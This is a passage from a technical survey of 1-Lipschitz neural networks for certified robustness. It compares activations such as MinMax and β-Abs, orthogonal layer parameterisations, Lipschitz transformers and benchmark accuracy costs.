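In higher dimensions, the counterpart of |x| is a cone. Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to make the output at the centre of a sphere of radius 1 differ as much as possible from the average output on the sphere. The largest possible difference is 1, which requires a cone of slope 1.

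| Input dimensions | Layers | ReLU | MinMax | FullSort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Adding layers helps MinMax networks considerably and ReLU networks only a little. But MinMax's advantage depends on the Lipschitz constraint. In a conventional CIFAR-10 classifier without the constraint, Anil and colleagues measured 95.3% accuracy with ReLU and 94.6% with MinMax. The advantage also depends on the linear layers, because a weight matrix can shrink the gradient as easily as an activation can. Many of these networks therefore combine MinMax with orthogonal layers.

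### What sorting networks can approximate

A classifier might need to compute more than |x| and a cone. The best-known general result on what MinMax networks can compute is a universal approximation theorem. Anil and colleagues proved that MinMax networks with constrained weights can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

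The proof uses the fact that MinMax computes maximums and minimums. Given networks for two functions f and g, we can run them side by side and apply MinMax to their outputs to get max(f, g) and min(f, g). The set of functions these networks can compute is therefore closed under both operations. A linear function with slope at most 1 can match any two values that a 1-Lipschitz function takes at two points. These two properties are enough to complete the proof, by a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation.

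The theorem does not cover the networks that most papers on ℓ2 certification train. It requires a limit on the ∞-norm of each weight matrix after the first layer, which is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, whereas GloRo Nets are bounded through spectral norms. Running two networks side by side can break a limit on the spectral norm. For example, the row (1, 0) has spectral norm 1, but two stacked copies turn the input (1, 0) into (1, 1), which has length √2. Anil and colleagues left the spectral-norm case open, although they had not found a function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. Classifiers also have one logit per class, and the theorem's extension to several outputs covers only the ℓ∞ distance, which measures a perturbation by its largest single change. The theorem also gives no limit on the size of the network and no guarantee that training will find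 the right weights.

Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, proved that the theorem still holds with only three layers when the activation is FullSort, again for a single output and the ℓ∞ distance. Two layers seemed too few, since their two-layer networks failed to learn a simple surface made of three flat pieces.

### ReLU in residual networks

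ReLU can also produce a universal approximator if the layers have a different structure. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied residual layers of the form

z → z − τWᵀ ReLU(Wz + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. Every such layer is 1-Lipschitz. Murari and colleagues proved that networks of these layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, under the ℓ2 distance that most certification work uses.

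This doesn't contradict the theorem of Anil and colleagues, which applies to networks that alternate linear layers with an activation and have no residual connections. A single residual layer of this kind can compute MinMax, for example with τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1, 1)/√2. For z = (1, 3), Wz is √2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The layer then subtracts 2√2 × (−1, 1)/√2 = (−2, 2) from z and returns (3, 1). For z = (3, 1), Wz is negative, so ReLU returns zero and the layer returns z unchanged. The layer either leaves small changes to its input as they are or reflects them, and both preserve the gradient's length. The proof by Murari and colleagues uses layers like this one to build maximums and minimums, so it shows that ReLU can work by reproducing what MinMax does.

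General-purpose methods overestimate the Lipschitz constant of the layer above. The usual rule for a residual block gives a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, when the correct value is 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) tests LipSDP, a much tighter method that finds a Lipschitz bound by solving an optimisation problem. With MinMax rewritten as a residual ReLU network, LipSDP still gave a bound of √2. The paper recovers the correct value only by adding constraints specific to sorting, such as the fact that sorting preserves the sum of each group.

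The universality result leaves the network's first linear map unconstrained and requires only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz. Murari and colleagues point out that existing networks of this type do constrain that map, so the theorem does not show that those networks are universal. A second theorem covers a new design that explicitly constrains every part. Its width is fixed at three more than the number of input values, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10, but its depth is unlimited. Each residual layer in this design applies MinMax to its first two values. For several outputs, the approximating networks may not be 1-Lipschitz. The paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence that either design would match MinMax in a trained classifier.

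### ReLU and MinMax in GloRo Nets

Leino and colleagues trained some GloRo Nets with MinMax and others with ReLU. The table compares their MinMax networks with the ReLU networks they trained using the TRADES-style loss. Those ReLU networks certified at least as many images as the ones trained with plain cross-entropy.

| Benchmark and radius | Certified, ReLU | Certified, MinMax | Clean, ReLU | Clean, MinMax | Seconds per epoch, ReLU | Seconds per epoch, MinMax |
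|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.6% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 51.9% | 62.8% | 92.8% | 97.0% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 51.0% | 58.4% | 67.9% | 77.0% | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 15.6% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 35.5% | 13.7 | 40.3 |

MinMax networks certified more images than ReLU networks in every case, by 1.1 percentage points on the easiest task and by 6.8 to 10.9 points on the others. Clean accuracy also rose, so the gain in robustness did not come from a loss of accuracy.

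In the paper's CIFAR-10 comparison, the GloRo Net's whole improvement over the strongest earlier deterministic method, BCP (Lee et al., 2020), came with the switch from ReLU to MinMax. BCP certified 51.3%, and the GloRo Net with ReLU certified 51.0%. Leino and colleagues write that their ReLU networks outperform or match the earlier methods, but on Tiny-ImageNet the ReLU network certified 15.6% and BCP 20.1%.

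However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation. On Tiny-ImageNet, the MinMax network trained for 800 epochs with five rounds of power iteration per step, while the ReLU network trained for 500 epochs with one. At the listed speeds, training would take about nine hours for MinMax and two for ReLU. On CIFAR-10, both trained for 800 epochs, but the ReLU network trained at a slightly larger radius and on more heavily altered images, with rotations and shears that were not used for the MinMax network. Each of these differences could have lowered the ReLU network's score. MinMax also made each epoch about twice as slow on CIFAR-10, although Anil and colleagues note that a purpose-built implementation can make it as fast as ReLU.

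Measurements by Leino and colleagues complicate the explanation based on lost gradients. They searched for the steepest slope in the neighbourhood of each of 100 test images. On MNIST at radius 1.58, the ReLU network had an average local slope of 2.1 and a global bound of 3.2, while the MinMax network had an average slope of 0.8 and a bound of 2.3. The ReLU network was therefore closer to its bound, and the same was true on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. If ReLU's main problem were that its slopes fell short of the bound, we would expect the opposite. A more likely explanation is that the ReLU networks stayed steep by giving up nonlinearity, which would also account for their lower clean accuracy. This evidence is only suggestive, because the search can miss the steepest slope.

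### Householder activations, β-Abs and N-activations

Several later activations generalise MinMax. The Householder activation replaces the fixed comparison between x and y with a direction v of length 1 that the network learns. Pauli and colleagues write it as

φ(z) = z if vᵀz > 0, and φ(z) = z − 2(vᵀz)v otherwise.

The second case reflects z in the plane perpendicular to v. With v = (1, −1)/√2, the condition is x > y and the reflection swaps x and y, which is MinMax. Changing v is equivalent to rotating the values before and after MinMax, which the neighbouring linear layers can already do. Householder networks therefore compute the same set of functions as MinMax networks, as Prach and Lampert point out in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023).

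*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a simpler activation than MinMax in a 1-Lipschitz network designed to scale to billions of parameters. This activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the values in a layer and leaves the others unchanged. It needs no comparisons between values, and β controls how nonlinear the layer is.

At β = 0.5, a rotation turns β-Abs into MinMax. For a pair (x, y), the steps are:

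1. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees to get ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).
2. Take the absolute value of the first entry.
3. Rotate back, which gives ((x + y + |x − y|)/2, (x + y − |x − y|)/2).

MinMax returns the maximum and the minimum of x and y. This is the same as rotating the pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of the first coordinate, and rotating back. For example, (1, 3) becomes (−1.41, 2.83), then (1.41, 2.83), and finally (3, 1). The rotations preserve length, so the surrounding orthogonal layers can absorb them.

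Hu and colleagues compared the activations in a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters. The certified figures are for radius 36/255.

| Activation | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax | 84.4% | 72.7% | 56.9% | 43.5% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.9% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
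| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% | 56.5% | 43.2% |

MinMax and β-Abs at β = 0.5 can express the same functions, so the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 points in certified accuracy must come from training. Raising β to 0.75 adds only another 0.3 points, which is weak evidence that the extra nonlinearity helps. At β = 1, where no value passes through unchanged, accuracy falls slightly on both benchmarks.

In the rotated coordinates, MinMax takes the absolute value of one coordinate, which folds the space along a line, like a sheet of paper, without stretching it. But the fold brings points on opposite sides of the crease closer together, and later 1-Lipschitz layers cannot move them apart again.

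Prach and Lampert used this fact to find a function that MinMax networks cannot compute when every layer has spectral norm at most 1. Their N-function rises with slope 1 up to x = −½, falls with slope −1 until x = ½, and then rises with slope 1 again. A network needs at least one fold to produce these bends. Two points δ apart, at equal distances on either side of the first fold, are at most cδ apart after it, where c is below 1 and does not depend on δ. The network's outputs at these points can therefore differ by at most cδ. But when δ is large, the N-function's values at these points differ by almost δ, because the falling stretch has length only 1.

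This does not fully settle the question Anil and colleagues left open, because the proof requires inputs arbitrarily far apart and they asked about approximation on a bounded set. Prach and Lampert tested the bounded case by training small networks, with three layers of width 40, to fit the N-function between −3 and 3. The MinMax network still had a visible error after 1,000 epochs.

Their solution is the N-activation, which applies an N-shaped function to each value and learns where the two bends lie. They proved that networks with this activation can compute every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces. They did not prove the same for functions of several variables, such as image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs.

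In trained classifiers, the N-activation's extra expressive power made little difference. Prach and Lampert compared it with MinMax in nine settings, combining three kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. At radius 36/255, the N-activation certified more images in seven of the nine, but its average gain was 0.2 percentage points, with results ranging from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 0.9. The starting values of the bends mattered far more. In one CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy was 60.7% when the N-activation was initialized to be equivalent to MinMax up to a rotation, 56.8% with random bend positions, and 51.2% when it was initialized as the identity. They concluded that 1-Lipschitz networks may have other fundamental restrictions that matter more than the activation's lack of expressive power.

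## How are the layers kept within a Lipschitz bound?

Even with MinMax activations, a network certifies little robustness if its linear layers shrink the gradient. Ordinary training doesn't limit a weight matrix's largest singular value or keep the smaller ones from shrinking, so designers have to control them another way. Some add a term to the loss, while others use a formula that turns any set of parameters into a constrained layer, or an optimiser that moves only between orthogonal matrices. In comparisons so far, the choice of method affects memory and training time much more than accuracy.

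### Why orthogonal layers make the bound tight

If every layer has spectral norm 1, the network is 1-Lipschitz, but it may be far less steep than that. Suppose layer A leaves the first coordinate alone and halves the second, and layer B does the reverse:

A = diag(1, 0.5), B = diag(0.5, 1).

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose one linear layer halves the first of two coordinates and another halves the second, each leaving the other coordinate unchanged. Each layer has spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1, but together they halve both coordinates, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.5. Ten such layers in alternation still have a bound of 1, but their true constant is 1/32. With this bound, a network built this way can certify at most 1/32 of the distance to its decision boundary.

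If the first layer rotates the plane, turning (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), and the second swaps the two coordinates, the point (3, 4) moves to (−1.4, 4.8) and then to (4.8, −1.4). Its length stays 5. Both layers are orthogonal, so together they preserve every length, and the true Lipschitz constant equals the bound of 1. An orthogonal layer shrinks no direction, so it cannot reduce the steepness of the layer before it. Placing MinMax between the two layers also leaves the true constant at 1.

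Only a square matrix can be orthogonal, but a CIFAR-10 classifier has to reduce 3,072 input values to ten, so not all of its weight matrices can be square. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains how non-square matrices behave. A matrix with fewer rows than columns can have rows of length 1 at right angles to each other. It then maps some input directions to zero, but its transpose preserves length, so the gradient passes back through it undiminished. A layer that widens its input can preserve every distance on the way forward and still shorten the gradient on the way back.

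### Holding the bound down through the loss

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty for each weight matrix W:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm here is the root of the sum of squared entries and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on the penalty alone, with the right step size, replaces each singular value σ by 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which is a classical method for finding a nearby orthogonal matrix. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 in four steps.

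During training, the classification loss also pulls the weights in other directions, and running the correction to convergence after every update would take too much computation. The layers therefore end up close to orthogonal, but with no strict bound. Across layers, small excesses multiply: if thirty layers each have a spectral norm of 1.02, the product is 1.8, and certificates computed with a constant of 1 could be too large by that factor.

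*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) recounts another objection to orthogonality. Takeru Miyato and colleagues argued that pushing every singular value towards 1 limits the information a layer's spectrum can carry. Their alternative, spectral normalisation, divides W by its largest singular value. This enforces the bound as long as the estimate of that singular value is accurate, but it also scales down all the other singular values.

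GloRo Nets leave the weights free, measure each spectral norm by power iteration, and let the loss discourage large ones. LiResNet, the architecture that Hu, Zou and colleagues built in 2023 to take this approach to ImageNet, makes the measurement accurate for residual blocks. An ordinary residual block has an activation inside its sub-network, so only the usual loose rule applies, 1 plus the sub-network's constant. LiResNet's linear residual block computes

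x + Wx = (I + W)x,

where W is a convolution, and applies the activation afterwards. The sum is itself a single convolution, so power iteration can measure its spectral norm directly. If W = diag(−0.5, 0.1), the usual rule gives 1.5, but the true norm of I + W is 1.1. Over twelve such blocks, the rule gives a bound of about 130 and direct measurement gives 3.1.

The linear residual block can be written as a plain convolution, since adding x only adds 1 to the weight at the kernel's centre. It helps in training because, with small initial weights, I + W is close to the identity, which is orthogonal. A deep stack of plain convolutions with small weights would instead shrink its input to almost nothing.

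Measuring the bound can cause numerical problems during training because the product of the blocks' norms appears in the loss. In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues report that this product occasionally overflowed on ImageNet in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format common in large-scale training, so they had to train LiResNet with 32-bit numbers.

### Turning free parameters into orthogonal matrices

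A parameterisation computes the layer's weights W from an unconstrained matrix θ, using a fixed formula that makes the layer 1-Lipschitz for any θ. The optimiser adjusts θ rather than W. Each training step has to evaluate the formula and pass gradients through it, but after training W can usually be computed once and stored.

Two of the formulas begin with A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that transposing it reverses its sign. Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter's Cayley layer (2021) uses

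W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If A has rows (0, −½) and (½, 0), W is the rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). W is orthogonal for any skew-symmetric A because transposing I + A gives I − A, and the two matrices commute, so all the factors in WᵀW cancel. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which rules out every reflection.

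Skew orthogonal convolution, or SOC, which Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed in the same year, uses the matrix exponential:

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

For the same A, this is a rotation by half a radian. The infinite sum is exactly orthogonal, but SOC computes only five terms in training and twelve afterwards. Because SOC scales A to spectral norm 1, stopping at A⁵/120 can stretch a vector by up to 0.09%. With twelve terms, the error is negligible for one layer.

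The block reflector orthogonal layer, BRO, avoids the series. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, define it by

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. W reverses every vector in the space that V's columns span and leaves every perpendicular vector alone. For V = (1, −1)ᵀ it swaps two coordinates. The formula is exact and inverts only a small matrix, with one row for each column of V. If V were square, W would be −I whatever its entries, so the layer could learn nothing.

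A single BRO layer cannot represent most orthogonal matrices, such as a rotation by 90 degrees, because its matrix W is always symmetric. Two reflections in a row can make a rotation, so a deep network is less restricted. The BRO and Cayley formulas never produce the same matrix, because BRO matrices always have −1 as an eigenvalue and Cayley matrices never do. Networks using either formula nevertheless reach similar accuracy, which suggests that the set of orthogonal matrices a single layer can represent matters little.

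### Layers that are only nearly orthogonal

Rescaling a matrix is cheaper than making it orthogonal. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, multiply a free matrix P by a diagonal matrix D:

W = PD, with Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

They call this an AOL layer. Its spectral norm is at most 1 because the square of the norm is the largest eigenvalue of DPᵀPD, which has the same eigenvalues as D²PᵀP. The absolute values in each row of D²PᵀP add up to 1, and no eigenvalue of a matrix can exceed the largest such row sum.

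If P's columns are at right angles, PᵀP is diagonal, D rescales each column to length 1, and W is orthogonal. When columns overlap, the layer loses some steepness. For example, if P has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), W has singular values 1 and 0.41, so the layer shrinks inputs along one direction to less than half their length.

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer, SLL, applies the same rescaling inside a residual layer. It builds on the convex potential layer, CPL, which is the ReLU residual layer in Murari and colleagues' theorem with its step size set to the maximum, 2/‖W‖². CPL divides by a single number for the whole layer and needs power iteration to find it. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, give each hidden unit its own divisor:

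x → x − 2WᵀT⁻¹ ReLU(Wx + b), with Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ · qᵢ/qⱼ.

T is diagonal, and the positive numbers qᵢ are learnable. The program can read the divisors off the weights without any iteration.

Hu and colleagues observe that AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal during Lipschitz-based training, although their formulas don't require it. Large margins require the network's output to change quickly with its input, and a layer that shrinks a direction reduces that rate of change. This weakens the objection to orthogonality, at least for certified classifiers, because layers that could keep small singular values mostly don't.

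### Why convolutions need special treatment

A convolution slides one small kernel over the whole image. Written as a matrix, a layer with 64 channels on a 32×32 grid has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or more than four billion entries, so applying the Cayley formula to it directly is impractical. Normalising the kernel does not help either, because its overlapping copies reinforce each other on some signals and cancel on others. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but when applied along a single row of pixels, it turns a constant signal of ones into outputs of 1.4 and a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 into outputs of size 0.2.

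The Fourier transform separates these cases. It rewrites an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and scales all distances by the same constant. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution with one channel multiplies each wave by its own number. In the example, that number has size 1.4 for the lowest frequency and 0.2 for the highest. With c channels, each frequency has its own c×c matrix of complex numbers. The convolution preserves length exactly when every one of these matrices does.

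Cayley and BRO convolutions therefore transform the image and the kernel, apply their formula separately at each frequency, multiply, and transform back. A 32×32 grid has 1,024 frequencies, but symmetry roughly halves the work. The resulting kernel would cover the entire image if written out, so the layer keeps working with frequencies even after training. Lai and colleagues first add a border of zeros to the image to limit the effect of wrapping around.

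Other methods keep an ordinary small kernel and constrain it directly. Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) builds a k×k kernel from 2k − 1 orthogonal matrices so that the resulting convolution is guaranteed to be orthogonal. SOC applies its series to the image, so each extra term is another convolution. AOL computes its row sums from the overlaps between shifted copies of the kernel. For the kernel (0.6, 0.8), the sum is 1 + 0.48 + 0.48 = 1.96, and dividing the kernel by the square root of that sum gives (0.43, 0.57). The constant signal then keeps its size exactly, but the alternating one shrinks to a seventh of its size.

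Lai and colleagues built BRONet by replacing LiResNet's convolutions, whose Lipschitz constants are measured, with BRO convolutions. For ImageNet, they also replaced a learned downsampling layer with a pooling step that takes the L2 norm of each channel over all positions.

### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt uses orthogonal weight matrices instead of the penalty or the formula. The matrices start out orthogonal, and the optimiser takes only steps that keep them orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would break their orthogonality, just as a straight step from a point on a sphere leaves the sphere. For an orthogonal matrix X with gradient G, one update works as follows.

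1. **Project the gradient.** The optimiser computes G − X·sym(XᵀG), where sym(B) = (B + Bᵀ)/2. This removes the part of the gradient that would change lengths. What remains is X times a skew-symmetric matrix S. At X = I, for example, a gradient with rows (2, 1) and (−3, 4) leaves S with rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), which is a direction of pure rotation.
2. **Step by rotating.** The new matrix is X·exp(−ηS), where η is the step size. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, as in SOC, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.
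3. **Shorten the exponential.** SOC applies the exponential to the parameters themselves, which can be large, but here its argument is only one small update. Hu and colleagues measure the update by the root of the sum of its squared entries. Below 0.05 they stop the series at the squared term, below 0.25 at the cubed term and below 1 at the fourth power, and they compute the full exponential only for larger updates.
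4. **Correct the drift.** Once per epoch, the program decomposes X into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values, and replaces X with UVᵀ. This resets every singular value to 1 and gives the nearest orthogonal matrix.

The correction matters because the errors can accumulate. A series that stops at the squared term never shrinks a vector and usually stretches it slightly. At an update size of 0.05, the stretch is at most about two parts in ten million per step, but over 10,000 steps it could reach 0.2% in every layer.

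LipNeXt also stabilizes training with Lookahead, which normally moves the weights halfway back to earlier values every few steps. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero), so LipNeXt instead goes back to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated rotation. Without the once-per-epoch correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%, and without Lookahead it fell to 72.4%.

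This optimiser handles square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues motivate the replacement with a theorem about kernels that act on one channel at a time, on images that wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign.

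The reason is easiest to see in one row of pixels. Suppose a kernel preserves distances and its outermost non-zero weights are a and b. Take two images that each contain a single bright pixel, placed so that the kernel's outputs overlap in only one position. The images are at right angles as vectors, and a linear map that preserves distances also preserves right angles, so the outputs must be at right angles too. This requires their product at the overlap, ab, to be zero, which is impossible because neither weight is zero. The kernel can therefore have only one non-zero weight. This argument works only if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide for a kernel of width k, or five pixels for a 3×3 kernel, a condition missing from the published theorem. On a ring of three pixels, which is too narrow, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves every distance.

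A LipNeXt block uses shifts directly. It adds a learned value for each position, multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, and shifts some of them by one pixel. It then multiplies by Rᵀ and by a second orthogonal matrix, and applies the β-Abs activation. Without the shift, R and Rᵀ would cancel. One sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions, and the rest do not move. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 73.2% with this arrangement, 67.4% when every channel moved and 53.6% when none did. Each block passes information only one pixel further, so combining information from distant parts of the image takes many blocks.

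LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. On a machine with eight H100 processors, an epoch of ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains stably in bfloat16, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, for which current software has no comparably compact format.

### What the layers cost

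By 2024, published scores could not show which layer was best, because each paper used its own architecture and training budget. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven kinds of layer in the same plain convolutional network, with MinMax activations, the same loss and no residual connections around the layers. They fixed the training time at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 processor rather than the number of epochs, so networks with slower layers saw the data fewer times. The networks had between 1.5 million and 100 million parameters. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the training parameters and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255.

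They also derived formulas for computation and memory. The table applies these to one layer with a 3×3 kernel and 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, with 256 images per batch. It includes LOT, which computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) at each frequency using ten rounds of Newton's method.

| Layer | Work per image after training | Numbers stored in training (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 1 convolution | 17 |
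| AOL | 1 convolution | 17 |
| BCOP | 1 convolution | 17 |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms and products | 48 |
| CPL | 2 convolutions | 50 |
| SLL | 2 convolutions | 51 |
| SOC | 12 convolutions | 84 |
| LOT | Fourier transforms and products | 218 |

The order changes as layers get wider. For SOC and CPL, computation grows with the square of the number of channels, as it does for an ordinary convolution. For the other five methods, the computation needed to constrain the weights grows with the cube of the number of channels, and for Cayley and LOT it also grows with image size.

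The residual layers did well on certified accuracy. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) cites the comparison as evidence that CPL-type layers offer a good trade-off between robustness and computing cost, and Brau and colleagues credit the residual term. CPL and SLL already contain a ReLU, but Prach and colleagues found in preliminary tests that they performed better with MinMax layers in between. The comparison predates BRO and LipNeXt, and later networks do not use its plain architecture.

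Lai and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 inside LiResNet, with extra synthetic training images. Across seven kinds of layer, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for BRO. LiResNet's own layers, which have a measured bound and no built-in constraint, reached 78.1%. Even this small spread overstates the effect of the formulas, because an efficient layer helps mainly by leaving room for a larger network. Memory constraints limited the LOT network to two backbone layers and the Cayley network to six, while BRO and LiResNet had twelve.

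### Attention and Lipschitz transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most large models, do not fit into this scheme because standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors called tokens, which for an image represent small patches, and replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that the slope of this operation has no upper limit.

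Dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound, as an example with three single-number tokens shows. Suppose the tokens are 0, t and −t, and each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its product with the token being updated. For the token at 0, every product is zero, so the three weights are equal and the output is 0. If this token moves to a small value δ, weight shifts from −t towards t, and the output becomes about (2t²/3 + 1/3)δ. The layer therefore magnifies the change about 67 times when t is 10 and 6,667 times when t is 100. If the inputs are bounded, the slope is finite, but it can still be very large.

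One repair, also from Kim and colleagues, replaces the dot products with negative squared distances. The layer then has a Lipschitz constant, although the known bound grows with sequence length. LipsFormer (2023) replaces every component with a Lipschitz version, including layer normalisation. The slope of standard layer normalisation grows without limit as the values within a token become equal.

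Furuya and colleagues keep the products and change what the layer does with the average. Their attention layer is

x → x − η · Σⱼ pⱼAyⱼ,

where the yⱼ are the other tokens, the pⱼ are the attention weights and A is a learned matrix. This has the same structure as CPL, and it is 1-Lipschitz in x as long as η is at most 2 divided by the largest value of ‖Ay‖². In the one-dimensional case with A = 1, the slope is 1 minus η times the variance of the tokens. If every token lies between −t and t, the variance is at most t² and η is at most 2/t², so the slope stays between −1 and 1. But the guarantee of 1 covers a change to one token while the others stay fixed. An attacker who alters an image changes many patches at once, and for changes to the other tokens the theorem promises only some finite constant.

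Newhouse and colleagues trained text transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound. They capped the weight matrices after every update, removed layer normalisation, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. A model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare text. At 145 million parameters on internet text, a model with a bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to relax the caps until the bound was 10²⁶⁴.

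A bound that large certifies nothing, but it is probably very loose. On a sample of text, the largest value inside that network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The figures also use a different distance, the largest root-mean-square change in any token, so a bound of 10 here is not directly comparable to a bound for an image classifier.

Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt uses part of the transformer's design but replaces attention with shifts, which mix information between patches. Earlier work on unconstrained networks had found that very simple operations can replace attention for this purpose.

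## How much accuracy does global robustness cost on image benchmarks?

In 2021, making a CIFAR-10 classifier globally robust lowered its accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Leino and colleagues trained a conventional network that correctly classified 85.7% of the test images, while a GloRo Net with the same layout correctly classified and certified 58.4% at radius 36/255. Better layers and larger networks have since raised the certified figure to 73.2%, but a good conventional network reaches 93% to 95%, so the gap is still about 20 to 22 points.

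### Where the points went in 2021

The GloRo Net's clean accuracy was 77.0%, 8.7 points below the conventional network's. PGD attacks within the radius lowered it by 7.8 points, to 69.2%. Certified accuracy was another 10.8 points lower, at 58.4%, and nobody knows how many of the predictions that withstood the attacks but were not certified are robust.

The relevant loss depends on the user. Someone who faces no attacks and ignores the abstentions loses only the first 8.7 points. Someone who does face attacks is better off with the GloRo Net, since PGD cut the conventional network's accuracy to 31.9%. A user who wants a guarantee with every answer loses the full 27.3 points.

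Leino and colleagues also estimated how much of the unexplained 10.8 points comes from a loose Lipschitz bound. Replacing the bound with the steepest slope their search found would raise certified accuracy from 58% to about 64%. The true constant can't be smaller than a slope the network has, so even an exact global bound would recover at most about six points. The other five or so must come from images where the network is less steep nearby than at its steepest point, or where PGD missed a successful attack.

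The same breakdown looks very different on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark and radius | Conventional, clean | GloRo, clean | GloRo, under PGD | GloRo, certified | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 3.5 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% | 36.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 27.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% | 13.5 |

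On MNIST at radius 0.3, robustness barely reduces accuracy, but the attack also does little damage to the conventional network, which kept 96.9% accuracy. At radius 1.58, the attack cut the conventional network's accuracy to 45.4%. The GloRo Net's clean accuracy was still only two points lower than the conventional network's, so almost all of its 36-point loss appears under attack or at certification.

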